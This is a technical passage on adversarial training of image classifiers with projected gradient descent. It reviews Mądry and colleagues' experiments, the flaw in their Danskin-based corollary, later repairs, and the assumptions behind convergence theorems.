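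Adversarial training with a seven-step attack takes about eight times as much computation per batch as ordinary training, because each attack step requires one pass of backpropagation and the weight update requires another.

### An example on a square

A made-up loss with two inputs is enough to show how PGD can succeed where FGSM fails, and how PGD can fail too. Let the allowed set be the square on which both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and let the loss be

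$$g(\delta) = \delta_1 - 0.2\,\delta_2 + \delta_1\delta_2, \qquad \nabla g = (1 + \delta_2,\; \delta_1 - 0.2)$$

At the origin the gradient is (1, −0.2), so FGSM with ε = 1 raises the first coordinate and lowers the second, moving to (1, −1). The linear approximation at the origin predicts a loss of 1.2 there, but the actual loss is 0.2 because the product term subtracts 1.

PGD from the origin with α = 0.25 starts in the same direction and then changes course.

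| Step | Position | Gradient at that position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, −0.2) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.25, −0.25) | (0.75, 0.05) | 0.24 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0.3) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.25) | (1.25, 0.55) | 0.89 |
| 4 | (1, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.8) | 1.4 |
| 5 | (1, 0.75) | (1.75, 0.8) | 1.6 |
| 6 | (1, 1) | (2, 0.8) | 1.8 |

After one step, the second entry of the gradient changes sign, so the attack starts to raise the second coordinate. At step 5 the first coordinate would reach 1.25, but clipping returns it to 1. The final loss of 1.8 is the maximum on the square. The loss is linear in each coordinate when the other is fixed, so a maximum must occur at a corner, and the other three corners give 0.2, 0.2 and −2.2.

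The outcome depends on the starting point. From (−0.8, −0.9) the gradient is (0.1, −1), so the first step goes to (−0.55, −1.15), which clipping changes to (−0.55, −1). The gradient there is (0, −0.75), so the next step leaves the first coordinate unchanged and lowers the second, which clipping returns to −1. The attack stays at this point however long it runs, with a loss of 0.2, a ninth of the maximum. Another start would probably avoid this, since only about 14% of uniformly random starts on this square get stuck at 0.2. The chance that three independent starts all get stuck there is about 0.3%.

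An attacker can run PGD from several starts and keep the best result, in case some starts lead to the lower maximum. This works well here because most starts lead to the better maximum. If only one start in a million led to 1.8, an attacker might run PGD thousands of times, get 0.2 every time, and conclude that 0.2 was the maximum.

### The loss-landscape experiments

The loss of a real network could easily resemble the bad version of this example, with thousands of dimensions instead of two. Mądry and colleagues examined whether it does on MNIST and CIFAR10, for both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks.

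In the first experiment, they ran PGD 20 times on the same image, each time from a uniformly random point in its ℓ∞ ball, and plotted the loss after each step. The loss rose fairly steadily and levelled off after a few steps. The 20 curves ended close together, especially on CIFAR10. The final losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

They then took five images from each data set and ran PGD on each image from 100,000 random starts until the loss levelled off. For both kinds of network, the final losses for each image fell in a narrow range, without extreme outliers.

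To check whether all the runs were finding the same point, the researchers also compared the end points with one another. These were typically about as far apart as two random points in the ball. For a CIFAR10 image, with colour values on the 0 to 1 scale, that distance is about 1.4, while opposite corners of the ball are about 3.5 apart. The angles between the perturbations were close to 90°, so they had almost nothing in common. Along the straight line between two of these maxima, the loss dropped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point in the ball.

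So PGD was finding many different perturbations that raised the loss by about the same amount. Mądry and colleagues compared this to a common belief about ordinary training, that a network's loss has many local minima in its weights with similar values. The differences between the perturbations don't matter for the min-max objective, because it depends only on the value of the maximum loss, and the runs reached similar values.

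The experiments also gave more evidence against relying on the gradient at the original image. Some successful perturbations pointed partly against that gradient, so a linear approximation at the image would have predicted a lower loss. Perturbations agreed less with the gradient as they grew. In plots for five CIFAR10 images, the FGSM direction sometimes raised the loss faster close to the image, but the PGD directions always reached a higher loss by the edge of the box.

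The 100,000 restarts cover only five images per data set and can't exclude a rare, much higher maximum. A maximum that attracted one start in 10,000 would be found about ten times on average, but one that attracted one in ten million would be missed 99% of the time. In a space with 3,072 dimensions, a region can occupy a far smaller fraction of the space than that and still contain harmful images. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist, and argued only that they seem hard to find with gradients.

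### The conjecture about first-order attackers

A first-order attack uses only the values and gradients of the loss. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on input gradients would find significantly better local maxima than PGD does. If this is right, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every first-order attack, which is why they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary.

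The conjecture goes well beyond the experiments, which showed that one algorithm, started at random points, reaches similar losses on a few images. It covers every algorithm of the same class, on every image, even for networks that nobody had trained yet. An algorithm that chooses its starting points differently, or maximizes a different function of the scores, could in principle find points that plain PGD rarely reaches.

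They supported the conjecture by attacking their trained networks in other ways. One attack replaced cross-entropy with a loss due to Carlini and Wagner, which compares the correct class's score with the wrong classes' scores. On CIFAR10, 30 steps with this loss left 46.8% accuracy, compared with 45.8% for 20 steps of ordinary PGD. On MNIST, with 40 steps and one start, the Carlini-Wagner loss left 94.0% and ordinary PGD left 93.2%. A 40-step targeted attack, which aims for a chosen wrong class, was slightly stronger, leaving 92.7%. These results fit the conjecture, but the Carlini-Wagner attack was PGD with a different loss, so it didn't independently test the search method.

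They also compared their approach to modern cryptography, which protects only against attackers with limited computing power. The comparison explains why someone might settle for security against first-order attacks, but it doesn't imply a similar level of assurance, since the evidence for the conjecture in 2017 was one team's experiments.

To make it easy for others to look for counterexamples, the same team released the weights of a robust MNIST network in *mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), after an initial contest in which the weights were secret, and kept a public ranking of white-box attacks. PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts reduced the network's accuracy to 89.62% in November 2017. The best attack on the list, from August 2021, reduced it to 88.00%. A gap of 1.6 points after almost four years supports the conjecture fairly well for this network, although PGD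 did less well in later tests on other networks.

### Settings and results

To train a network, Mądry and colleagues replaced each image in a batch with the altered version that PGD returned, then took an ordinary SGD step on the weights. They justified computing the weight gradient at the altered image by citing Danskin's theorem, a classical result about the gradient of a maximum. The loss on the altered images fell steadily during training.

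The MNIST network was small, with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and one fully connected layer of 1,024 units. The training attack took 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. With ordinary training, the same architecture correctly classified 99.2% of clean test digits and 6.4% of those perturbed by FGSM. The next table shows the adversarially trained network under white-box attack.

| Attack on the MNIST network | Random starts | Accuracy |
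|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | – | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 89.3% |

Using more starts and more steps reduced accuracy by almost four points compared with the attack used in training. This is consistent with the narrow range of losses in the restart experiments, because accuracy depends on whether any start changes the predicted class. On an image near the boundary between two classes, a slightly higher loss can be enough to change it. The average loss can therefore be nearly right while the measured accuracy is several points too high.

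The main network for CIFAR10 was a residual network with layers ten times wider than in the standard version. In a residual network, shortcuts carry each block's input past its layers. Training used ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2, and the strongest test attack took 20 steps of the same size. The table compares three ways of training this wide network, all under white-box attack.

| Training of the wide CIFAR10 network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
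|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network shows extreme label leaking: it is more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. Starting FGSM from a small random perturbation made little difference, with accuracy at 95.0%. Judged by FGSM alone, this network would have been by far the best of the three, but 20 steps of PGD defeat it on essentially every test image, a worse result than for ordinary training.

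By contrast, the network trained on seven-step PGD attacks lost only about four more percentage points of accuracy when the attack took 20 steps. But its clean accuracy was almost eight points lower than with ordinary training.

These results contradicted Kurakin and colleagues, who had found in 2016 that training on multi-step examples gave no robustness. Among other differences between the studies, Kurakin and colleagues worked on ImageNet, kept half of each batch clean, and started their attacks at the unaltered image. Neither paper isolates the difference that mattered, so the 2017 results don't show that random starts alone explain the disagreement.

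Mądry and colleagues also attacked the trained networks at values of ε other than the one used in training. At smaller values, accuracy was the same or higher, as expected. Above the training value, the CIFAR10 network's accuracy fell gradually, but the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply just past 0.3. They found a likely reason in the MNIST network's weights. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and each had a single nonzero weight. In effect, the layer had learned to ignore pixels below certain brightness levels that seemed to suit ε = 0.3 in particular.

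The CIFAR10 figures were a large advance in 2017 but are now mainly of historical interest. On the RobustBench leaderboard, the method has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the top entry has 93.68% and 73.71%. The top entry also uses adversarial training, but its network is much larger and its training data includes 300 million added synthetic images.

### When the computed loss is too low

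The guarantee from a small robust loss requires the true maximum, and PGD returns only the loss at some allowed perturbation $\hat\delta$. For every image,

$$L(\theta, x+\hat\delta, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Projected gradient descent computes a lower bound on the maximum loss. A high loss proves that the network is vulnerable, because the attacker has found an image that causes it, but a low loss may mean either that the network is robust or that the search failed.

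The FGSM-trained network had a misleadingly low average loss of 0.00557 on FGSM-altered training images. If FGSM had found the true maxima, the bound above would limit successful attacks to 0.8% of the training images. But PGD reduced the network's test accuracy to 0.0%. Poor generalization to new images can't explain this, because the network was 95.1% accurate on FGSM versions of the same test images. The inner search had failed to find the maxima, a failure that one-step training encourages.

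Training against PGD makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network only against ℓ∞ attacks, then tested it with ℓ2 attacks. PGD couldn't find adversarial examples even at quite large budgets such as ε = 4.5, and an earlier version of the paper described this as significant resistance to ℓ2 perturbations. The later version withdraws that claim. Changes of this size can alter which digit the picture shows, so real robustness was implausible, and an attack that uses only the network's decisions, not its gradients, showed that the network was much more vulnerable than PGD had suggested.

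The brightness thresholds probably explain the failure. A filter outputs zero for any pixel below its threshold, so the gradient for that pixel is zero too. Under the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, this hardly affects the search, because a black pixel can't get bright enough to cross a high threshold anyway. An ℓ2 budget of 4.5, however, is enough to turn 20 black pixels completely white. The loss wouldn't change until those pixels became much brighter, and PGD doesn't brighten them because their gradient is zero.

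On this network, an attacker without access to gradients did better than one with access, which also fits poorly with the idea that first-order attacks are the strongest practical ones. Mądry and colleagues had argued that attackers without gradients know less and should therefore be easier to resist.

A low training loss can also be misleading when the search is good, because the objective averages over the distribution of all images and training uses only a sample of it. The PGD-trained CIFAR10 network had an average loss of 0.0218 on altered training images, which would mean that the training attack succeeded on at most about 3% of them. The same seven-step attack succeeded half the time on test images.

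Proving robustness for a given image requires an upper bound on the maximum loss. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* describes two ways to get one. Exact combinatorial search finds the true maximum but is far too slow to repeat for every example during training. Convex relaxation replaces the network's possible outputs with a larger, simpler set, and the highest loss over that set can't be lower than the true maximum. Training on such bounds gives networks with provable robustness, but the tutorial reports that PGD training tends to produce higher accuracy both on clean images and under the strongest known attacks. This is the usual argument for using PGD training even though it can't prove that a network is robust.

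## From 2017: the weight update and the gradient of a maximum

PGD handles only the inner maximization. Lowering the robust loss also requires finding how the maximum changes when the weights change, and for a deep network there is no formula for the maximum that one could differentiate. Mądry and colleagues computed the weight gradient at the altered image that PGD returns, relying on a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. The method works well in practice, but the corollary they drew from the theorem is false.

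### One update and its cost

Cevher's lecture slides *Mathematics of Data* (2023) give the training loop. With a $K$-step PGD attack and a batch of $m$ images, one update of the weights θ goes as follows.

1. Draw a random batch of images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$.
2. With θ fixed, run $K$ steps of PGD on each image to find a perturbation $\delta_i$.
3. With $\delta_i$ fixed, compute the weight gradient of the loss on the altered image $x_i + \delta_i$.
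4. Average these gradients over the batch and take an SGD step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

The loop runs on any network for which backpropagation can compute both the input gradient and the weight gradient, whatever the network's layers, widths or activations.

An attack with $K$ steps adds $K$ forward and backward passes to the one that ordinary training needs, so the 40-step attack used for MNIST brings the total to 41. For CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images, a seven-step attack requires 350,000 input gradients per epoch. The steps must run one after another because each starts where the previous one ended.

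Counting passes slightly overstates the computation required. When a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the forward pass, the input gradient and the weight gradient each take about the same amount of arithmetic. If each counts as one unit, an attack step takes about two units, because it can skip the weight gradients, and a weight update takes three. Seven attack steps and one update then take 17 units, just under six times as much as an ordinary update.

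### Why the attack stays fixed

Step 3 ignores the fact that different weights would have led to a different perturbation. To see why this is usually harmless, write $g(\theta,\delta) = L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ for the loss on one image, $\delta^*(\theta)$ for the worst perturbation, and $\phi(\theta) = g(\theta, \delta^*(\theta))$ for the worst-case loss. If $\delta^*$ moves smoothly with the weights, the chain rule gives

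$$\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*) + \left(\frac{\partial \delta^*}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\delta\, g(\theta,\delta^*)$$

Step 3 computes the first term. In an ℓ∞ ball, the second term is zero because, for each coordinate of $\delta^*$, either the loss has zero slope or the coordinate doesn't move when the weights change slightly. If the coordinate is strictly between −ε and ε, the loss must be flat in that coordinate, since otherwise the attacker could increase the loss by moving it. If the coordinate is at the edge and the loss would keep rising beyond it, a slight change in the weights leaves it at the edge.

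We can check this with the linear classifier from the discussion of FGSM, because its maximum has a formula. With weights (2, −1), input (0.6, 0.4), label +1 and ε = 0.2, the worst input is (0.4, 0.6), which gives a loss of 0.598. If we hold that input fixed, the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights is (0.4, 0.6). Differentiating the formula for the worst margin, $w^\top x - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$, gives $x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$, which is also (0.4, 0.6). The gradient of the loss is (−0.18, −0.27), and a step with η = 1 moves the weights to (2.18, −0.73) and lowers the worst-case loss to 0.499.

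Differentiating through the attack itself would not help much. The ℓ∞ version of PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, which don't change when the weights move slightly, except at the rare points where a sign flips. With the random start fixed, the perturbation that PGD returns is therefore constant over small regions of weight space, with jumps between them. The extra term that differentiating through the attack would add to the weight gradient is zero inside each region and undefined at the jumps.

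### Danskin's theorem

The chain-rule argument assumed that the worst perturbation is unique and moves smoothly. Danskin's theorem needs neither assumption, but its conclusion is about directional derivatives. The directional derivative of φ at θ in the direction $h$ is the slope seen by someone setting off from θ along $h$:

$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \lim_{t \to 0^+} \frac{\phi(\theta + th) - \phi(\theta)}{t}$$

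A descent direction is one in which this slope is negative, so that a short enough step lowers the function. As Mądry and colleagues state it, the theorem has three conditions:

- The set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed perturbations is nonempty and compact. An ε-ball is compact because it is bounded and includes its boundary.
- For every δ in $\mathcal{S}$, the loss $g(\theta,\delta)$ is differentiable in θ.
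- The gradient $\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta)$ is continuous in θ and δ together.

Let $\mathcal{S}^*(\theta)$ be the set of all perturbations that attain the maximum. Then φ has a directional derivative in every direction, and

$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta)$$

The loss at each maximizing perturbation has its own slope along $h$. These losses are all equal at θ, so after a small step along $h$ the one that rises fastest (or falls slowest) is the largest, and φ has that slope. If there is only one maximizer, every directional derivative comes from the same vector, so φ is differentiable at θ and its gradient is $\nabla_\theta g$ at the maximizer. The theorem doesn't require the loss to be convex in the weights or concave in the perturbation, which is why it looked suitable for neural networks.

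When the maximizer is unique, φ matches the loss at the worst perturbation only to first order, though Mądry and colleagues describe the two as locally the same. Let $g(\theta,\delta) = \theta\delta - \delta^2/2$ with δ between −1 and 1. For θ in the same range, the attacker picks δ = θ, so $\phi(\theta) = \theta^2/2$. At θ = 0.5, φ and the loss with δ fixed at 0.5 have the same value and the same slope, 0.5. At θ = 0.6, φ is 0.180 but the loss at the old perturbation is 0.175, so the attack has to be rerun after every update.

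Accounts of the theorem often omit the condition that the maximizer is unique. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), for instance, states without this condition that the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient of the objective at the optimum.

### Where the corollary goes wrong

Mądry and colleagues derived a stronger statement, Corollary A.2 in their appendix. They claimed that for any maximizer $\bar\delta$, unique or not, if $\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\bar\delta, y)$ is nonzero, its negative is a descent direction for the worst-case loss.

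The proof takes $h$ to be that gradient and applies Danskin's formula. Since $\bar\delta$ is one of the maximizers, the maximum is at least as large as its own term:

$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta) \;\ge\; h^\top h = \|h\|_2^2 > 0$$

This part is correct, and it means that a short step along $h$ raises the worst-case loss. The proof then concludes that a step along $-h$ lowers it. For a differentiable function that would follow, because reversing the direction reverses the sign of the slope. But directional derivatives are one-sided, and a function with a sharp bend can rise in both directions. Applying Danskin's formula to $-h$ gives

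$$\phi'(\theta; -h) = -\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta)$$

The direction $-h$ is a descent direction only if this minimum is positive, which means that the gradient at every maximizer makes an angle of less than 90° with $h$. The proof bounds the maximum instead of the minimum.

Cevher's slides give a counterexample with a single weight. Let the attacker choose δ between −1 and 1, and let the loss be θδ. Then

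$$f(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in[-1,1]} \theta\delta = |\theta|$$

At θ = 0 the loss is zero whatever the attacker does, so every δ is a maximizer, including δ = 1. The gradient there is 1, so following the corollary means decreasing θ. But a step of any size η > 0 leads to θ = −η, where $f$ has risen from 0 to η. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues published this refutation in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), and stress that the learning rate makes no difference.

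There is an easy objection to this example. The point θ = 0 is the minimum of $|\theta|$, so no direction could have lowered the loss and nothing was lost except one step. But with two weights the same thing can happen away from the minimum. Let the attacker choose $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, each between −1 and 1, and let the loss be $2\delta_1\theta_1 + \delta_2\theta_2$. The maximum is

$$f(\theta) = 2|\theta_1| + |\theta_2|$$

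At θ = (0, 1) the attacker must choose $\delta_2 = 1$, but any value of $\delta_1$ is equally good. If the attack returns $\delta_1 = 1$, the gradient is (2, 1), and a small step of size η leads to (−2η, 1 − η), which raises the loss from 1 to 1 + 3η. If the attack returns $\delta_1 = -1$, the loss rises by the same amount. A descent direction does exist, because lowering $\theta_2$ alone by η reduces the loss to 1 − η.

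### How much ties matter

The corollary fails only when two or more perturbations tie for the maximum. In a later talk, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher argues that such ties are normal. His evidence is the pattern from the 2017 restart experiments, in which separate attacks end at different perturbations with similar losses.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the losses are similar but not equal. If one perturbation gives a higher loss than all others, even by a tiny margin, the maximizer is unique and Danskin's theorem gives a true gradient. But training takes steps of finite size, so an update at a near-tie can still raise the loss, as it can at a tie. In the $|\theta|$ example at θ = 0.01, δ = 1 is the only maximizer and the slope of 1 is right, but a step with η = 0.1 overshoots to θ = −0.09 and raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.09. A learning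 rate below 0.02 would have lowered the loss here, while no learning rate does at an exact tie.

Minimizing a maximum also tends to create ties. Training lowers the loss at the worst perturbation until another perturbation is just as bad. After that, it has to lower the loss at both to reduce the maximum.

### Danskin's Descent Direction

The formula that refutes the corollary also suggests a repair, which is to use the gradients at several maximizers. Latorre and colleagues call their method Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). The full set of maximizers may be infinite, so the method works from a finite number $M$ of adversarial examples and, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, looks for the best weighted combination of their gradients. The weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_M$ of the combination can't be negative and must add up to 1. With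 $v_j$ for the gradient at the $j$th adversarial example, the steepest direction comes from the shortest such combination:

$$v = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \alpha_j v_j, \qquad \alpha \text{ chosen to minimize } \|v\|_2$$

The weight update is then a step along $-v$. Because $v$ is the shortest combination, $v^\top v_j \ge \|v\|_2^2$ for every $j$, so if $v$ isn't zero, a short step lowers the loss on all $M$ examples. If $v$ is zero, no direction lowers all $M$ losses.

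In the two-weight example, the gradients for $\delta_1 = 1$ and $\delta_1 = -1$ are (2, 1) and (−2, 1). Their shortest combination is the average, (0, 1), so the step leaves $\theta_1$ unchanged and lowers $\theta_2$. At the minimum of $|\theta|$, the gradients are 1 and −1 and their shortest combination is 0, so the method correctly stays there.

The method depends on finding a varied set of maximizers. Suppose the attack had returned $\delta_1 = 0.5$ and $\delta_1 = 1$. The gradients would be (1, 1) and (2, 1), the shortest combination would be (1, 1), and a step of size η would raise the loss to 1 + η, because the sample contains no negative values of $\delta_1$. Finding a varied set also takes more computation. With a separate $K$-step attack and a separate weight gradient for each of the $M$ examples, an update takes $M(K+1)$ passes, or 80 for ten examples and seven steps.

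Latorre and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR10. Networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalization (an operation that rescales a layer's values using statistics of the current batch) satisfy the theorem's conditions. On these networks, robustness rose faster early in training than with PGD, and training was more stable. However, *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports that PGD still does better on networks with ReLU and batch normalization, and that current theory can't explain why. Cevher's talk includes an ablation that puts batch normalization, ReLU and momentum (which adds part of the previous step to the current one) back into the smooth set-up.

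The correct direction had an advantage on networks built to suit the theorem, but the incorrect one did better on the kind people actually train. Cevher remarks that the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice.

Convex problems offer one possible reason. If the loss were convex in the weights, the gradient at any maximizer would be a subgradient, the slope of a plane that touches φ and never goes above it. A step against a subgradient can raise the loss, but a short enough step always brings the weights closer to the best ones. The two-weight example is convex, with its minimum at (0, 0). From (0, 1), the misguided step with η = 0.1 leads to (−0.2, 0.9). The loss rises from 1 to 1.3, but the distance to the minimum falls from 1 to 0.92. Repeated steps with a shrinking learning rate would converge to the minimum. A deep network's loss isn't convex in its weights, so this is at best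 an analogy, but it shows that a method can work without lowering the loss at every step. SGD on random batches doesn't lower the loss at every step in ordinary training either.

### Networks with bends

Two more of the theorem's conditions fail in practice, and Mądry and colleagues discussed both. The first is smoothness. ReLU units have a sharp bend where their input is zero, and max-pooling units, which pass on the largest of several values, have one wherever two values tie for largest. The gradient $\nabla_\theta g$ jumps at these points. They argued that these points have measure zero, meaning that a randomly chosen point has no chance of being one of them, so training should never encounter them.

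The attack does not choose points at random, however, and on a ReLU network the worst perturbation is often at a bend. Within each linear region, the scores are linear in the input, so the cross-entropy loss is convex in δ, and a convex function has no isolated maximum in the interior of a region. Any isolated maximum must be at a corner formed by the sides of the ε-ball, by the bends between regions, or by both.

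A loss with one weight, θ, illustrates the consequences. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, so let the loss be $1 - |\delta - \theta|$ with δ between −1 and 1. For any θ in that range, the attacker picks δ = θ, exactly on the bend. The worst-case loss is then 1 whatever θ is, so the correct gradient is 0. If the attack stops slightly short, at δ = θ − 0.001, the loss is still 0.999, but its gradient with respect to θ is −1. With the smooth loss $1 - (\delta-\theta)^2$, the same error in δ would give a gradient of −0.002.

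Smoothness therefore matters even if training never lands exactly on a bend. An attack that comes close to the maximizer gives nearly the right gradient if the loss is smooth, but can give an entirely wrong one if the loss has bends. The training loss fell steadily in 2017, which suggests that this doesn't happen often enough on real networks to stop training.

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem for losses that aren't smooth but can't change arbitrarily fast. It replaces the ordinary slope with Clarke's directional derivative, roughly the steepest slope in a given direction among nearby points. An exact maximizer still gives an element of the generalized subdifferential, the set that replaces the gradient. This covers ReLU, but only if the attacker finds an exact maximum.

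### Attacks that miss the maximum

PGD finds local maxima at best, and the same paper warns that a suboptimal perturbation can give a useless direction for the weight update, or even a zero gradient, which stops training. For example, suppose there are only two perturbations, one that causes a loss of 0.9 whatever the weight θ is, and one that causes a loss of 1 + θ. At θ = 0 the second causes the larger loss, and lowering θ would reduce the maximum. An attack that returns the first perturbation has found 90% of the maximum loss, but the gradient of that perturbation's loss with respect to θ is zero.

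Mądry and colleagues answered this by restricting the attacker. Any local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set $\mathcal{S}'$ of perturbations around it. Applying the theorem to $\mathcal{S}'$ gives a descent direction against an attacker limited to that set, so the update makes progress on at least this adversarial example.

This is true, but it hardly needs Danskin's theorem. With δ held fixed, $g(\theta,\delta)$ is an ordinary function of the weights, and a small step against its gradient lowers it. The reply doesn't establish what happens to the loss elsewhere in the ε-ball. The set $\mathcal{S}'$ also changes with every image and every update, so successive steps may not reduce any single objective. Training on FGSM examples also lowers the loss at each point the attack returns, yet it produced a CIFAR10 network that misclassified every test image under a PGD attack.

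The remaining evidence is experimental. Mądry and colleagues relied on the falling loss during training, which is measured with the same attack that the network trains against. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply when the inner problem is solved inexactly, but reports that the resulting networks are robust in tests, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

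### What convergence theorems assume

Even a correct descent direction at every step wouldn't prove that training ends at a low robust loss. Proving that requires a convergence theorem, and several exist. To apply in practice, they would have to cover networks with many layers, ReLU units and batch normalization, trained with random batches, momentum and an attack of about ten steps.

The earliest results for nonlinear networks assumed extremely wide networks with random initial weights. Training such a network can fit the data while each weight barely moves. Over such short distances the output is almost linear in the weights, so the outer problem behaves almost like a convex one. Gao and colleagues used this approach in 2019 for networks with smooth activations, but the width and total computation required grow exponentially with the number of inputs. CIFAR10 has 3,072 inputs, and even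 2 raised to that power has 925 digits. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues reduced the requirement to a polynomial in the number of inputs and allowed ReLU. Both results depend on a particular initialization, and both guarantee a low training loss only against whatever attack the training loop uses. They guarantee a low robust loss only if that attack is assumed to always find the true maximum. Neither result covers networks of practical width trained against PGD.

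Wang and colleagues, also in 2019, turned to the quality of the attack. They measured how far a perturbation $\hat\delta$ is from being a local maximum by asking how much a linear approximation at that point could still gain within the ε-ball. With $a$ for the input gradient at $x+\hat\delta$ and an ℓ∞ budget, the measure is

$$c(\hat\delta) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} (\delta - \hat\delta)^\top a = \varepsilon\|a\|_1 - \hat\delta^\top a$$

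A value of zero means that, to first order, no small move helps the attack. The measure can therefore detect an attack that stopped too early, but not one that converged to the wrong point. In the earlier PGD example, with a loss on a square, the gradient at the FGSM point, (1, −1), is (0, 0.8) and the measure is 1.6, so the attack hasn't converged. The measure is 0 at the true maximum, (1, 1), but also at (−0.55, −1), where PGD got stuck with a ninth of the maximum loss.

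Their convergence theorem assumes that the loss is smooth, and strongly concave in the perturbation within each ε-ball. Strong concavity means that the loss curves downwards everywhere like a dome, so it has only one maximum in the ball and the attack can't converge to the wrong one. Under these conditions, the weights approach a point where the gradient of the robust loss is small, up to an error that depends on how precisely the attack converged. The concavity doesn't match what attacks on trained networks find, since the 2017 restarts found many separate maxima within the same ball. The theorem places no limit on width or depth, but its conditions exclude ReLU.

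In 2023, theorists obtained a guarantee for two-layer networks of any width by changing the loss that the attacker maximizes. The usual logistic loss is almost flat when the margin $z$ is large. The modified attacker maximizes the reflected loss, $-\log(1+e^{z})$, whose slope approaches −1 as $z$ grows. This gives the attack a strong gradient where the usual loss has almost none, which makes it possible to prove that PGD converges. The result covers the whole training process from any initialization and doesn't require enormous width or an ideal attacker. But it applies only to two-layer networks and assumes that a straight boundary can separate the classes, which isn't true of photographs of cats and ships.

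Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, study a different game, in which both players are two-layer neural networks with random initial weights. The players take turns making one gradient step. The objective has a separate term for each player and a term that couples the networks' outputs through fixed matrices. It is strongly convex in one player's outputs and strongly concave in the other's, but has neither property in the weights, which the paper calls hidden convexity. If the networks are wide enough, the players reach an approximate equilibrium with high probability, and the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

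Adversarial training is one of the applications that motivate the paper, but the paper's setting matches it only loosely. In PGD training, the attacker has no weights and searches for a new perturbation for every image, which then passes through the defender's own network. A second theorem lets the players optimize inputs directly, but the networks receiving those inputs have fixed random weights, so the theorem has little bearing on a network in training. The equilibrium is also a saddle point in the strict sense, which adversarial training doesn't need to find.

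The activation functions must be twice differentiable, which excludes ReLU, though Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis say the results extend to smooth approximations of it. The required width grows with the cube of the number of training examples, divided by the number of inputs. For CIFAR10, that is about 40 billion hidden units, with more than 100 trillion weights between them and the input, leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor that depends on the convexity. No network in use comes near this width, and the largest in the scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues had 316 million weights in total. The width is only a sufficient condition, so smaller networks may still converge.

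### Linear models with an exact attack

Linear classifiers avoid most of these difficulties because the inner maximum has a formula and the loss is convex in the weights. Any remaining difficulty must come from the min-max objective itself, not from a weak attack. Feng and Paudice study gradient descent on this problem with any fixed learning rate, assuming that a linear classifier can still separate the classes after the attack.

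Their first result is favourable because the direction of the weights converges to the one that leaves the largest margin under attack. Earlier work had shown this only for learning rates that shrink exponentially with the square root of the number of inputs. But convergence is slow. After $t$ steps, the distance from the best direction is at most of order $\ln\ln t / \ln t$, a ratio that is 0.19 after a million steps and still 0.15 after a billion. They also prove that convergence is no faster than this on one data set of two points.

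The second result is less favourable, because no single rate holds for all data sets, even though the loss on any one data set eventually falls roughly in proportion to $1/t$. For any number of steps $T$ above a modest threshold, Feng and Paudice construct a data set on which the robust loss after $T$ steps is still above a positive constant, whatever the learning rate. If training continues, the loss rises infinitely often. In ordinary logistic regression, by contrast, the loss never rises after a certain time.

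The data set has a single example with one large input and a huge number of tiny ones, each smaller than the attacker's budget. The robust margin contains the term $-\varepsilon|w_j|$ for every weight, so for the tiny inputs the robust loss has the same kind of bend as $|\theta|$. Each update holds the perturbation fixed and overshoots zero, so the perturbation is reversed at the next update. The loss rises even between points where the gradient exists and is exact, so the finite step across a bend causes the rise, not the choice among tied maximizers. The construction is rather extreme as a warning about practice, since it uses $16T^4$ tiny inputs, or 1.6 billion for 100 steps. But it shows that an exact attack and a convex loss aren't enough to make the robust loss fall steadily.

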